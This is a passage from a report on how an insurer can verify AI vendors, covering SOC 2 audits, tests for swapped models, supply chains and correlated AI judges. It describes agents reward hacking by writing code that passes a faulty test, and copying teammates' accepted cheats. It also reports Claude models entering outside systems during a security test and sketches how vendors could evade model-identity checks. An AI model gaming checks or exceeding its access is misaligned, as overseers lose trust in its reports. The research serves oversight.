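The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so it is unclear how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Without re-checks, for instance, an assigned auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. The setting also differs from AI in ways that probably made honest auditing easier. Two people who measure the same chimney a few days apart can expect similar results, but they could reasonably disagree about whether a vendor's risk assessment is adequate. The Gujarat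 regulator could also cut off a plant's electricity, whereas a software vendor that fails an examination may only have to find another auditor.

The vendor chooses and pays its SOC 2 auditor, much as the ordinary plants in Gujarat did with theirs. Software companies also sell tools that collect evidence for the examination, and some refer their customers to a network of accounting firms. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) lists ways this can compromise an auditor. An auditor may get most of its clients from one tool company, which may also set the deadline or include the examination in a fixed-price package. That auditor has reason to avoid reporting bad news, which would displease both the client and the company that referred it.

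The accounting profession relies on peer review, in which accountants inspect other firms' work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) reports that the AICPA has told reviewers that reviewing one file is often not enough. Where they see warning signs, they may need to compare several, often about five. If different clients have identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests, the auditor has not met professional standards. Peer review resembles the Gujarat re-checks but is weaker, because the reviewer reads the auditor's files and doesn't repeat the tests at the client. An insurer can make a similar comparison if several of its suppliers' reports come from the same auditor.

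To avoid these problems in audits of frontier developers, Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, urgent work on other ways of paying auditors, and a body to oversee them. The Gujarat results support all three proposals, but also suggest that an oversight body would need to repeat some of the auditors' tests.

### The accusations against Delve

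Delve, a startup worth $300 million at its peak, sold AI software that helped companies get through security audits quickly, and it reported more than 1,700 customers. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused the company of fraud in *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), alleging that it had faked evidence and written auditors' conclusions for firms that approved them without real checks. DeepDelver also alleged that Delve skipped major requirements while telling clients they were fully compliant, and that its "US-based auditors" were Indian firms operating through American shell companies.

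The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) describes the writer as a former client. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that the accusations concerned SOC 2 and ISO 27001, a widely used security standard. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* lists Lovable, 11x and Wispr Flow among the customers that announced they were moving to Delve's competitors. All three sell AI products, so a buyer of AI might read reports from vendors like them.

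In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve denied the accusations and said it issued no reports, because independent, licensed auditors tested the controls and signed the final versions. It attributed the similar wording to standard frameworks and said the ready-made policies and board minutes were only templates for customers to edit.

This defense is partly reasonable, because companies that follow the same criteria will describe many controls in the same words. But standard wording doesn't explain identical risk assessments and tests, which are the AICPA's concern. Delve also said that customers received a draft report to edit before the auditors tested the controls. Management writes part of a SOC 2 report, so an early draft of that part would be normal. But DeepDelver alleged that the drafts already contained the auditor's conclusions, which would not be normal.

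The company's tone changed within about two weeks. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, chief executive Kaushik wrote that Delve had grown fast and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He said the company was removing audit firms that didn't meet its standards, stopping any automation that interacted with audits, and offering customers free new audits. He still rejected the main accusations, calling the evidence fabricated or taken out of context, and said an attacker had become a customer under false pretenses to steal the company's data.

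Delve conceded that it had recommended some auditors it no longer considered good enough and that its automation had reached into the audit process. Those admissions are serious but much narrower than the accusation, and Delve did not admit to fake evidence or prewritten conclusions. The startup accelerator Y Combinator dropped Delve from its directory, which shows that a backer wanted to distance itself from the company but doesn't establish fraud. Fortune's *Greenboard raises $15.5 million Series A to keep compliance from slowing down* (May 2026) still described the matter as allegations.

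Buyers could decide how to treat these reports without waiting for a verdict. Scape, a Delve customer, said in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its security controls existed independently of Delve, and that the open question was whether Delve had properly verified them. A worthless certificate doesn't show that a vendor is insecure. In the earlier example, the insurer's estimate would return to 10%, or somewhat higher if careless vendors are more likely to choose an easy examination.

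### When attestation is worth having

The best argument for attestation is that it saves money. A vendor with 300 customers would need about six full-time engineers to give each customer a week of an engineer's time every year. One shared report costs far less, and it gives small buyers the work of an expert they could not afford to hire. The drawback is that any mistake the auditor makes affects all 300 customers.

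Attestation also records who made each statement, so managers who sign a false assertion will find it harder to claim later that they never promised anything. Auditors can lose their licenses, and Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, told the Journal of Accountancy that an accountant can be liable even for false claims that others make on the firm's behalf. These risks deter a large firm with a reputation and assets to lose, but they would hardly worry the kind of shell company that DeepDelver described. IANS says that companies that relied on a flawed report may also face some of the legal exposure.

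Finally, preparing for an examination can improve a company. A ten-person startup may not list who can open its customers' files until an auditor asks. There is evidence for this effect from Gujarat, where plants polluted less once audits became more accurate. But many plants had exceeded the limits during more than a decade of the old audits, so requiring an audit was not enough.

These arguments are strongest for ordinary security, because the criteria are well established, the controls change slowly, and a second examiner could repeat most of the tests. The arguments are much weaker for an agent's decisions, which can change whenever somebody edits its instructions or replaces its model. An insurer can reasonably accept a Type II report from a capable auditor as evidence about passwords, backups and staff access, as long as the report covers the right product. The insurer can then spend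 its time on what the auditor left out, such as whether the model answering its claims today is the one the vendor promised.

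## Checking that the promised model does the work

An insurer that uses an AI agent to process claims needs to know whether the model named in the contract is the one reading them, much as a fund's investors need to know whether its assets exist. The Depository Trust Company could have confirmed whether Madoff held the shares he reported, but no central record keeper can confirm which model is running, and the model can change from one claim to the next. The insurer can, however, send the model test prompts and compare its replies with those of a genuine copy.

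### Four ways to get something else

The vendor, or a routing service it uses, may charge for one model and run a different one. The incentive to substitute a cheaper model is strong. According to prices collected in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol cost 20 times as much per token (a word or piece of a word) as its GPT-6 Luna in September 2026. The swap may affect every request or only some, such as those that arrive at busy times.

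The provider may also run a compressed version of the right model. A model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and storing them less precisely (quantization) saves memory and money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta's Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test at full precision and 77.8% when compressed. Whether a compressed version counts as the promised model depends on what the vendor promised.

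A silent update changes a model or its hidden instructions without changing its name. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, reached users with altered instructions three times in 2025. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the other, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025).

Finally, people may be doing work that the vendor sells as automated. US prosecutors allege that workers in the Philippines and Romania handled purchases that Nate, a startup, promised its shopping app would complete with AI (Fortune, 2025). In April 2025 they charged Nate's founder and former chief executive, Albert Saniger, with defrauding investors (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*). The SEC filed a parallel case, according to Leiva (2025), a lawyer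 at Holland & Knight. Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025 (MLex, *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges*, 2025).

The alleged victims were Nate's investors, and a shopper whose order arrived may not have cared who placed it. An insurer would care, because strangers could be reading its customers' files. It could check for hidden workers by sending the agent 2,000 old claims at once in the middle of the night. At five minutes a claim, 20 people would need more than eight hours to process them, while software could finish much sooner. A slow response would justify asking who works on the claims, though it wouldn't prove that people do, since the vendor may limit how fast its software runs.

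### Comparing two sets of answers

An auditor needs a trusted copy of the promised model to check whether a service runs it. If the weights are public, as Llama's are, the auditor can download and run them. For a closed model such as GPT or Claude, the auditor can use the provider's official API.

Auditors collect many answers from both the service and their own copy of the model, then compare how often each answer appears. Comparing single answers doesn't work, because models usually choose their words partly at random. Even when Cai and colleagues turned this randomness off, none of the answers from several commercial services exactly matched those from their own copies across 100 queries. Differences in hardware and software are enough to change the wording.

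Miao and colleagues do this by asking a model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colors. Models tend to pick some options more often than others, and these tendencies differ between models. Suppose an auditor asks the trusted copy to choose a color 1,000 times, and it picks blue 600 times, green 300 and red 100. The vendor's service, asked 50 times, picks blue 20 times, green 15 and red 15.

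If both run the same model, the auditor can pool the answers to estimate how often it picks each color. Red makes up 115 of the 1,050 answers, so the vendor's 50 should include about 5.5 reds, not 15. The chi-squared statistic adds up these gaps over all six counts:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

Here it comes to 20.6. With three colors, the probability that the same model would produce a gap at least this large, called the p-value, is about e^(−20.6/2), or 1 in 30,000.

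Before the test, the auditor has to decide how small a p-value will raise an alarm. With a threshold of 5%, about one in 20 tests of an honest service will raise a false alarm. If the vendor's service had picked blue 25 times, green 15 and red 10, the p-value would have been about 7%, too high to raise an alarm. An insurer that tests an honest vendor every month at the 5% threshold has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95^12), so it should repeat the test before accusing the vendor.

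One question may not be enough, because a cheap model might choose colors in the same way as an expensive one but choose numbers differently. Miao and colleagues ask five questions, 50 times each, and combine the five p-values:

*T* = (1/5) Σ tan[π(0.5 − *p*)], and combined *p* = 0.5 − arctan(*T*)/π

This formula gives most weight to the smallest p-values. If one question gives 0.001 and the other four give 0.5 each, the combined value is 0.005, still well below the threshold.

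The experiments covered 16 current models, with each standing in for each of the others, for a total of 240 possible swaps. For the four models studied most closely, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time. The 250 requests cost less than five cents. Building the record of the trusted copy's answers took another 5,000 requests and cost up to 96 cents, but an auditor can reuse the record.

### Older and newer tests

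In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared ordinary text from a service with text from a trusted copy of the model. They had each model continue 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles, about ten times each, and counted the positions at which two continuations had the same token. If the service's continuations resemble each other more than they resemble the trusted copy's, the service and the copy probably differ. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test's median power, or probability of detecting a real difference, was 77.4% against compression and watermarking (hidden statistical marks in text). Replacing the model entirely was easier to detect, except between closely related Llama models, where power fell to about 75%.

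*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to identify a model by its mistakes about obscure facts. Near the limit of its knowledge, a model often repeats a wrong number when asked again, while other models give different ones. The four models tested for this repeated their earlier answers to such questions 84% to 93% of the time, and other models gave the same answers only 44% to 79% of the time.

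Fang and colleagues tested 16 models with 105 to 681 questions each. They detected all 155 swaps in which the replacement was cheaper or in the same price class, and had no false alarms in 16 trials without a swap. Sixteen trials are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate well above zero, although a later round of 28 also produced none.

### What auditors found in commercial services

Researchers have used these tests on services that people pay for. An endpoint here is one model offered by one service.

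| Audit | Services | Endpoints tested | Endpoints that differed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues, summer 2024 | Nine companies hosting Llama models | 31 | 11 (35%) |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Three unofficial resellers | 24 | 11 (46%) |
| Fang and colleagues, 2026 | Six reseller platforms | 28 | 7 (25%) |

Gao and colleagues could show only that the outputs differed from those of Meta's published weights. Compression or a badly configured setting, rather than fraud, might explain the difference. At the time, only two of the nine companies disclosed changes of this kind. Some differences were large. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from the original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. Liang co-founded that company, and the paper discloses the connection.

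The highest share comes from *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of "shadow APIs". These services resell access to leading models, often in countries where the official provider doesn't offer it, without documenting where they get that access. Zhang and colleagues found 17 of them in use in 187 academic papers. Individuals who didn't clearly identify themselves ran 15 of them. The researchers then tested eight models at each of three popular services with LLMmap, a program that matches answers to the most similar known model.

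Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched the wrong model. For example, two services that sold GPT-5 gave answers most like those of GLM-4-9B, a small model with public weights. In trials with known models, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of endpoints that served the advertised model, and that rate would produce about one false mismatch among 24 endpoints. But four of the 11 matched a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini. A reseller trying to save money would have little reason to make those swaps, so some of them may be LLMmap's errors.

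Price was a useful warning sign in the audit by Fang and colleagues. Six of the seven endpoints they flagged sold Anthropic's expensive Claude models, and none sold GPT-5.4. Seven platforms offered Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price. The cheaper version failed on five of these platforms, and the more expensive version failed on one.

The researchers chose popular or accessible services, so none of these percentages is the chance that an insurer's vendor has swapped its model. A regulated insurer shouldn't be buying from an anonymous reseller, but its vendor might be, or might use a routing service that does.

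### Why an honest service can fail and a dishonest one can pass

The most common cause of false alarms is probably a difference in settings. Fang and colleagues ran the promised models with various instructions, reference documents and levels of randomness, as a company building a product would. Gao and colleagues' method raised a false alarm in 29 of 30 trials, while Fang and colleagues' method raised none. The color-and-number test has the same weakness. Miao and colleagues found that moderate changes, such as an instruction to answer in lowercase, made an unchanged DeepSeek model fail the test at least 99% of the time.

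This is a serious problem for an insurer, because the vendor adds its own instructions to the model and the insurer normally sees only the finished agent. If the insurer asks a claims agent to pick a color, the agent may refuse, or give an answer that reflects the vendor's instructions more than the model. The insurer would need direct access to the model, or a trusted copy of the model running with the vendor's instructions. The vendor could instead test its own supplier and pass on the results, but those would not be independent evidence.

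Compression is much harder to detect than a complete swap. Cai and colleagues trained programs to tell the text of compressed models from that of the originals, and the programs were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The researchers also tried the Wikipedia test on mixtures of answers from a compressed model and the original. When the compressed model supplied 20% of the answers, the test flagged the mixture no more often than it would flag the original alone.

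Newer methods are better at detecting partial swaps. In simulations, Fang and colleagues detected a cheap substitute 95% of the time once it handled between 15% and 34% of requests, depending on the models. A substitute in the same class as the original had to handle 22% to 55% of requests to be detected as often. Methods such as the one in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) also estimate how many requests an audit needs and what fraction of the traffic went to the substitute. A vendor that swaps one request in 50 would probably still go undetected.

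A dishonest vendor could also recognize the test questions and send them to the promised model, while using a cheaper model for everything else. A request to choose a color 50 times would stand out because insurance customers don't ask claims agents to do that. Test questions that look like ordinary claims are harder to recognize, but they are also less likely to reveal the quirks that distinguish one model from another.

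### When there is no trusted copy

Sometimes the auditor has nothing to compare the vendor's model with. The vendor may have trained its own version of a model and offer it nowhere else, or the provider may have withdrawn the original. The official API can also change without notice, and an honest reseller might then fail the check because the auditor's record is out of date.

An auditor can still compare a service's current responses with its earlier ones. Every hour for more than four months, Chauvin and colleagues sent only the letter "x" to 189 endpoints and asked for one token in reply, along with log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each of several possible tokens. These probabilities provide much more information than the chosen token does. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of extra training. Hourly monitoring would cost about 14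 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

The researchers found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, all but three of them in models with public weights. That is a little under one change per endpoint per year. They asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply.

The companies have not confirmed the 37 suspected changes, so some may be false alarms, and the others could be anything from a new model to new hardware. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter supplied log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the replies. It looks for prompts to which a model is almost equally likely to give either of two answers, so that a tiny change can switch the reply from one to the other. Its developers ran it on 131 endpoints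 from 34 providers.

Watching for changes can't show that the service ran the promised model to begin with. If a vendor installs a cheaper substitute before the first measurement and never replaces it, the record will look stable. Even with the right model, a buyer can't easily tell how much computing it spends on reasoning before it answers. Many models let this amount vary, and a vendor could charge for the higher level and supply the lower. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) proposes a test for this that doesn't need a trusted copy of the model.

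### The undisclosed base of Composer 2

In March 2026, Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool, released its Composer 2 model without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor confirmed this after users noticed references to Kimi and pressed for an explanation, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Kimi employees with the discovery.

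Cursor's Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model went into the base model, Kimi, and that Cursor's own training accounted for the rest. The Decoder reports that Cursor had a commercial license to use Kimi through Fireworks, which hosts models.

An identity test would not have helped Cursor's customers. They got the model they asked for, Composer 2, and only Cursor could supply a trusted copy for comparison. If they had thought to compare it with Kimi K2.5, the extra training would probably have made the two differ, so a test for exact equality would have wrongly suggested that they were unrelated. A test for signs of a common origin, such as shared factual mistakes, might have found the connection, but only if someone already suspected Kimi.

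The base model may matter to a customer whose rules restrict where its software comes from, or who wants to know about the base model's faults. Cursor later published its training recipe and used it again for Composer 2.5, which is also built on Kimi, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. That disclosure is more useful to a customer than any of the statistical tests. An insurer should ask what its vendor's model was built from, as well as its name.

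### Signed files, confidential hardware and proofs

Statistical tests infer a model's identity from its behavior. Technical attestation is meant to establish that identity directly, but its main methods all need the cooperation of whoever runs or publishes the model.

The easiest check uses a signed model file. The developer runs the file through a hash function, which turns it into a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single weight. The developer then signs the code with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. This takes little time and shows that the file is the one the developer released. It doesn't show that a remote computer is using that file to answer claims, and an insurer that reaches a model through an API never receives the file.

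Confidential hardware can help a customer check what a service is running. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that the computer's owner can't secretly read or change. When the service starts, the hardware hashes the loaded software and signs a report with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. If the software also checks the model's weights, the customer can compare the report with the published hashes before sending any claims.

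Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown on a small Llama model running on one Nvidia H100 chip. The protection delayed the first token by 9% to 16%. It cut total output by 15% when the machine handled one request at a time, but by only 3% with 64 requests at once, which is closer to how a busy provider works. That slowdown is small enough for ordinary use. However, the customer has to trust the chip maker instead of the provider. The customer also needs to know what the approved software does, because a report can be accurate even if the program it identifies forwards claims to another model. Researchers have also broken the guarantees of confidential hardware.

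A cryptographic proof of computation lets a customer verify the model without trusting a chip. The provider first publishes a code that commits it to one set of weights without revealing them. With each answer, it supplies a mathematical proof that those weights produced the result, and the customer can check the proof without repeating the work. Producing the proofs is slow, however. Chauvin and colleagues report that one such system, zkLLM, takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

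Spot checks could reduce the computation needed for proofs. Suppose the provider records a commitment to every answer, and the insurer later picks 20 claims at random and demands proofs for them. If a substitute model handled 20% of the claims, the chance that the promised model handled all 20 picks is about 1% (0.8^20). The provider must not know in advance which claims the insurer will pick, or it could run the promised model only for those.

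| Method | What it can establish | Cost | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signed model file | The developer released this exact file | Very low | Whether the service uses the file |
| Confidential hardware | Approved software and weights are running | About 3% to 16% in speed in one test | Whether the chip is secure and the software does what the customer expects |
| Proof of computation | Particular weights produced this answer | Minutes per proof for a fairly small model | Whether the vendor committed to the right weights |

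These methods produce stronger evidence than a SOC 2 report, which doesn't identify the model behind each answer. But an insurer that buys a finished agent can't add them on its own. For now it may have to rely on the vendor's records, a contract that requires the vendor to announce changes, and statistical tests run through whatever direct access it can negotiate.

### The right model can still do the job badly

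The shadow API audit found that a service can pass an identity check and still perform much worse than the official model. All three services passed the fingerprint check for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they averaged 37% on a set of medical exam questions, compared with 84% for the official version. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause. The services may have used different settings, or the fingerprint check may have missed a change to the model. Either way, a buyer who had checked only the model's identity would have accepted a service that got most of the questions wrong. Even perfect proof of identity would not be enough, since the official version got about one question in six wrong.

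## Chains of vendors and models

An insurer that has confirmed which base model reads its claims has checked only one of its vendor's suppliers. The routing service, the cloud company and the maker of the second model are also fourth parties. The insurer has no contract with them but relies on them because its vendor does.

*Fortress and Gatekeeper* (Chen and Anwar, 2026) calls this transitive trust. If A trusts B and B trusts C, then A relies on C, often without having heard of it. A's reasons for trusting B may not extend to C. The insurer might have watched its vendor's engineers work for a year and still know nothing about how they chose a routing service.

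On November 9, 2025, Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used, learned that an attacker had copied a dataset that may have included the names, email addresses and approximate locations of OpenAI's users. OpenAI received the dataset 16 days later and told the affected users within 48 hours. On December 19 it corrected its notice, because the data also covered some ChatGPT users. The attacker never entered OpenAI's systems, and the data contained no chats or passwords. But OpenAI was still accountable to its users for the breach, and it couldn't tell them what had been copied until Mixpanel shared the dataset.

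### Tracing one claim through the chain

Suppose the insurer's agent pays for a kitchen repair that the policy excludes, and an internal auditor asks why. The insurer starts with its own records and works up the chain.

| Where the insurer looks | What it could learn | Its right to ask | Whether a record exists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its own systems | The claim, the photographs and the payment | Full | Yes |
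| Vendor | The agent's instructions that day, its request and the answer | Whatever the contract grants | Probably, for as long as the vendor keeps it |
| Routing service | Which provider received the request | None, though the vendor may ask | Perhaps only the route, without the text |
| Model provider | Which version of the model answered | None | Depends on the provider's terms |
| Maker of the second model | Why the second model approved the payment | None | Unknown, because the insurer doesn't know who the maker is |

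The insurer has contractual rights only against the vendor, and the full text of the request may not exist anywhere beyond the vendor. A routing service or provider that immediately deletes requests protects the customer's photographs but also destroys the evidence. The insurer can instead require the vendor to keep every request and answer, along with the model version the provider reported, but these records would not be independent evidence because they would come from the vendor.

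Even with good records, the insurer may have nobody to hold responsible. Loeb & Loeb warns that vendors may accept responsibility for errors in the parts they control and disclaim errors that come from the base model. In the kitchen case, the vendor could blame the model for misreading the policy, while the provider could blame the vendor's instructions. A vendor that relies on public AI models may also be unable to impose its customer's data restrictions on their providers. Loeb & Loeb suggests requiring the vendor to prohibit its model suppliers from training public models on the customer's data, even with names removed.

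### Whether layers weaken checking

A long chain can leave a buyer with less checking than a short one, even if every firm in it checks something. This can happen when each firm sees less of the original source than the one before it, assumes that the previous firm has already checked the source, and earns money only if the arrangement continues. Fairfield Sentry fits this description, since Citco and PwC both relied on records that originated with Madoff.

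Distance from the model makes it harder to know why an error happened, but often doesn't make the error harder to see. The insurer knows less than the model provider about why the agent misread an invoice, but it has the invoice and can see the mistake. It can also test the whole chain on old claims, whereas Sentry's investors had no way to test Madoff. An intermediary may see more than the firms on either side of it. A routing service that handles requests from thousands of companies could notice a change in a model's answers before any of those companies did.

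However, the insurer would learn less than Sentry's investors by checking the source directly. A feeder fund doesn't change the shares that pass through it, but the vendor adds instructions and tools to the base model, and the routing service may choose a different provider each time.

Relying on an earlier check is often sensible, because a specialist intermediary may vet a supplier better than the buyer could. A vendor that sells only claims software can try five base models on 50,000 claims from many insurers, which a small insurer could not afford to do. Aksia, a specialist of this kind, advised its clients not to invest with Madoff. Relying on an earlier check is risky when a firm doesn't know what it covered. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Claude models got into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests after an outside testing firm, Irregular, gave the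 models internet access through what Anthropic called a "misunderstanding".

Firms that profit from continuing can also lose money from a failure. A vendor that expects ten years of fees from an insurer has good reason to drop a bad supplier. But this incentive only works if the failure comes to light and the insurer can tell who caused it. It is also weaker for a vendor that has disclaimed the base model's errors. Concern for its reputation didn't keep Santander away from Madoff either.

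The number of layers in the chain matters less than whether each firm can produce its own evidence. For example, an insurer would be safer with four suppliers that can each show their test results than with one that can't.

### The arithmetic of stacked checks

Suppose the vendor, an outside auditor and the insurer's consultant all check the agent, and each misses 30% of serious faults. If their misses are unrelated, the chance that a serious fault gets past all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If the auditor and the consultant rely on the vendor's test results, the chance is 30%, because only the vendor has tested the agent.

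The insurer may not know whether the checks are independent. If it considers both possibilities equally likely, the chance that a fault gets through is 0.5 × 2.7% + 0.5 × 30%, or about 16%, which is about six times the figure for independent checks. The insurer would have to be about 92% sure that the checks were independent to bring the chance below 5%.

Hiring a fourth reviewer on the same terms would lower the risk only from 16.4% to 15.4%. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that everyone is relying on the vendor. The insurer would do better to ask the auditor and the consultant which tests they ran themselves.

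Adding reviewers can cause more faults to be missed if each reviewer checks less carefully because others are checking too. A reviewer who would miss 20% of faults alone might miss 60% when two colleagues are also looking. Three such reviewers would together miss 21.6% (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), slightly more than one reviewer working alone.

### Models that make the same mistakes

The vendor's second model is meant to catch the agent's errors before money goes out. It helps more if the two models make different mistakes.

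*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On 14,042 multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another set, with 349 models and usually more answer choices, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

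An AI judge, which is a model that grades other models' work, will mark a wrong answer as correct if it makes the same mistake itself. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those related to it. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own answer was wrong.

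Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge 39 models' written answers without an answer key. One judge, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

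Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Their measure allows for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²), so only agreement beyond that suggests a shared weakness. The researchers acknowledge that they found a correlation between similarity and judges' scores but did not establish its cause.

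Newer models also tend to fail on the same questions. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave a standard set of 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 models failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), about two and a half times the rate that correlations between pairs of models would suggest, although the exact figure is uncertain with only 17 cases. Voting among the models could not have produced correct answers to those problems. Chen compares this with a known weakness in the models that banks used to price bundles of loans, which could not fit both ordinary and extreme losses with a single correlation.

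Adding more judges is also a poor remedy. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The number of independent votes among *k* judges, whose errors have an average correlation of *φ*, is roughly

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*]

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. The panel was right 72% of the time, whereas nine independent judges would have been right about 94% of the time. Its best member alone scored 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The test was unusually hard because Kohli included many sentences on which people disagree and counted the majority view of 100 people as correct.

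*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) is closer to an insurer's work. Models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

A common suggestion is to take the checker from a different model family. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that shows how much this can help. If two models miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of faults and their misses have correlation *ρ*, the share that both miss is

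*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

In experiments with 15 models that judged whether statements were true, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. Those figures come from readings of the models' internal activity, so they may not hold for written answers. If they did, two models that each missed 30% of faults would both miss 16.6% of faults if they came from the same family, and 14.5% if they came from different families. Staying within one family but cutting each model's miss rate to 25% would lower the joint miss rate to 13%. The insurer should therefore care more about how accurate the checker is than about who made it. Even a closely related checker would be worth having, since it would cut missed faults from 30% to 16.6%.

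Gorbett and colleagues also suggest a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The insurer could ask both models whether "the policy covers this damage" is true and, separately, whether "the policy does not cover this damage" is true. If both models accept both statements, they share a mistake. This test cannot detect a shared error when both models confidently accept the false statement and reject the true one.

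### Cheating that spreads among agents

Agents that share their work can also learn bad behavior from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied reward hacking, in which an agent passes an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task properly. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models, and recorded the predictions and planned analyses in advance.

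Each agent had to write a short program and could run some tests on it. One test was faulty and could only be passed by a program that gave a wrong answer. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task. An honest agent could submit correct code or report the problem. An agent cheated if it wrote code that gave the wrong answer to pass the faulty test. In the team experiments, agents could also read a record of their teammates' submissions, usually labeled "accepted" or "rejected".

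These results, from several of the experiments, are all for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
| --- | --- |
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
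| An accepted cheat and a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
| An unlabeled cheat and the same warning | 20% |

The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but the rejected cheats stayed in the record, where other agents could copy them. Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat than afterwards.

Agents could also cheat without an example to copy. When Vaid told teams that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything.

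Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating could spread from a single agent. Each agent could see the work of six neighbors, and Vaid planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. None of the agents cheated when they moved on to a second problem, so the cheating did not always last.

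Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat. This is a weak reason to trust a brand, because the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did in another study that Vaid cites. About four-fifths of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so nobody yet knows how often agents copy cheats in claims work.

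An agent might invent a missing invoice date to satisfy an automatic check for complete files, and other agents that can read the approved file might then do the same. An insurer that tested each agent separately would miss this. It should test them together and ask the vendor whether the agents can see one another's approved work. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see.

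### Two break-ins through suppliers

LiteLLM is a free software package that lets a program send requests to many companies' models. On March 24, 2026, someone published two corrupted versions in the public library where programmers download such packages. These versions could steal passwords and access keys from any computer they were installed on. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they were available for about 40 minutes before the library blocked them.

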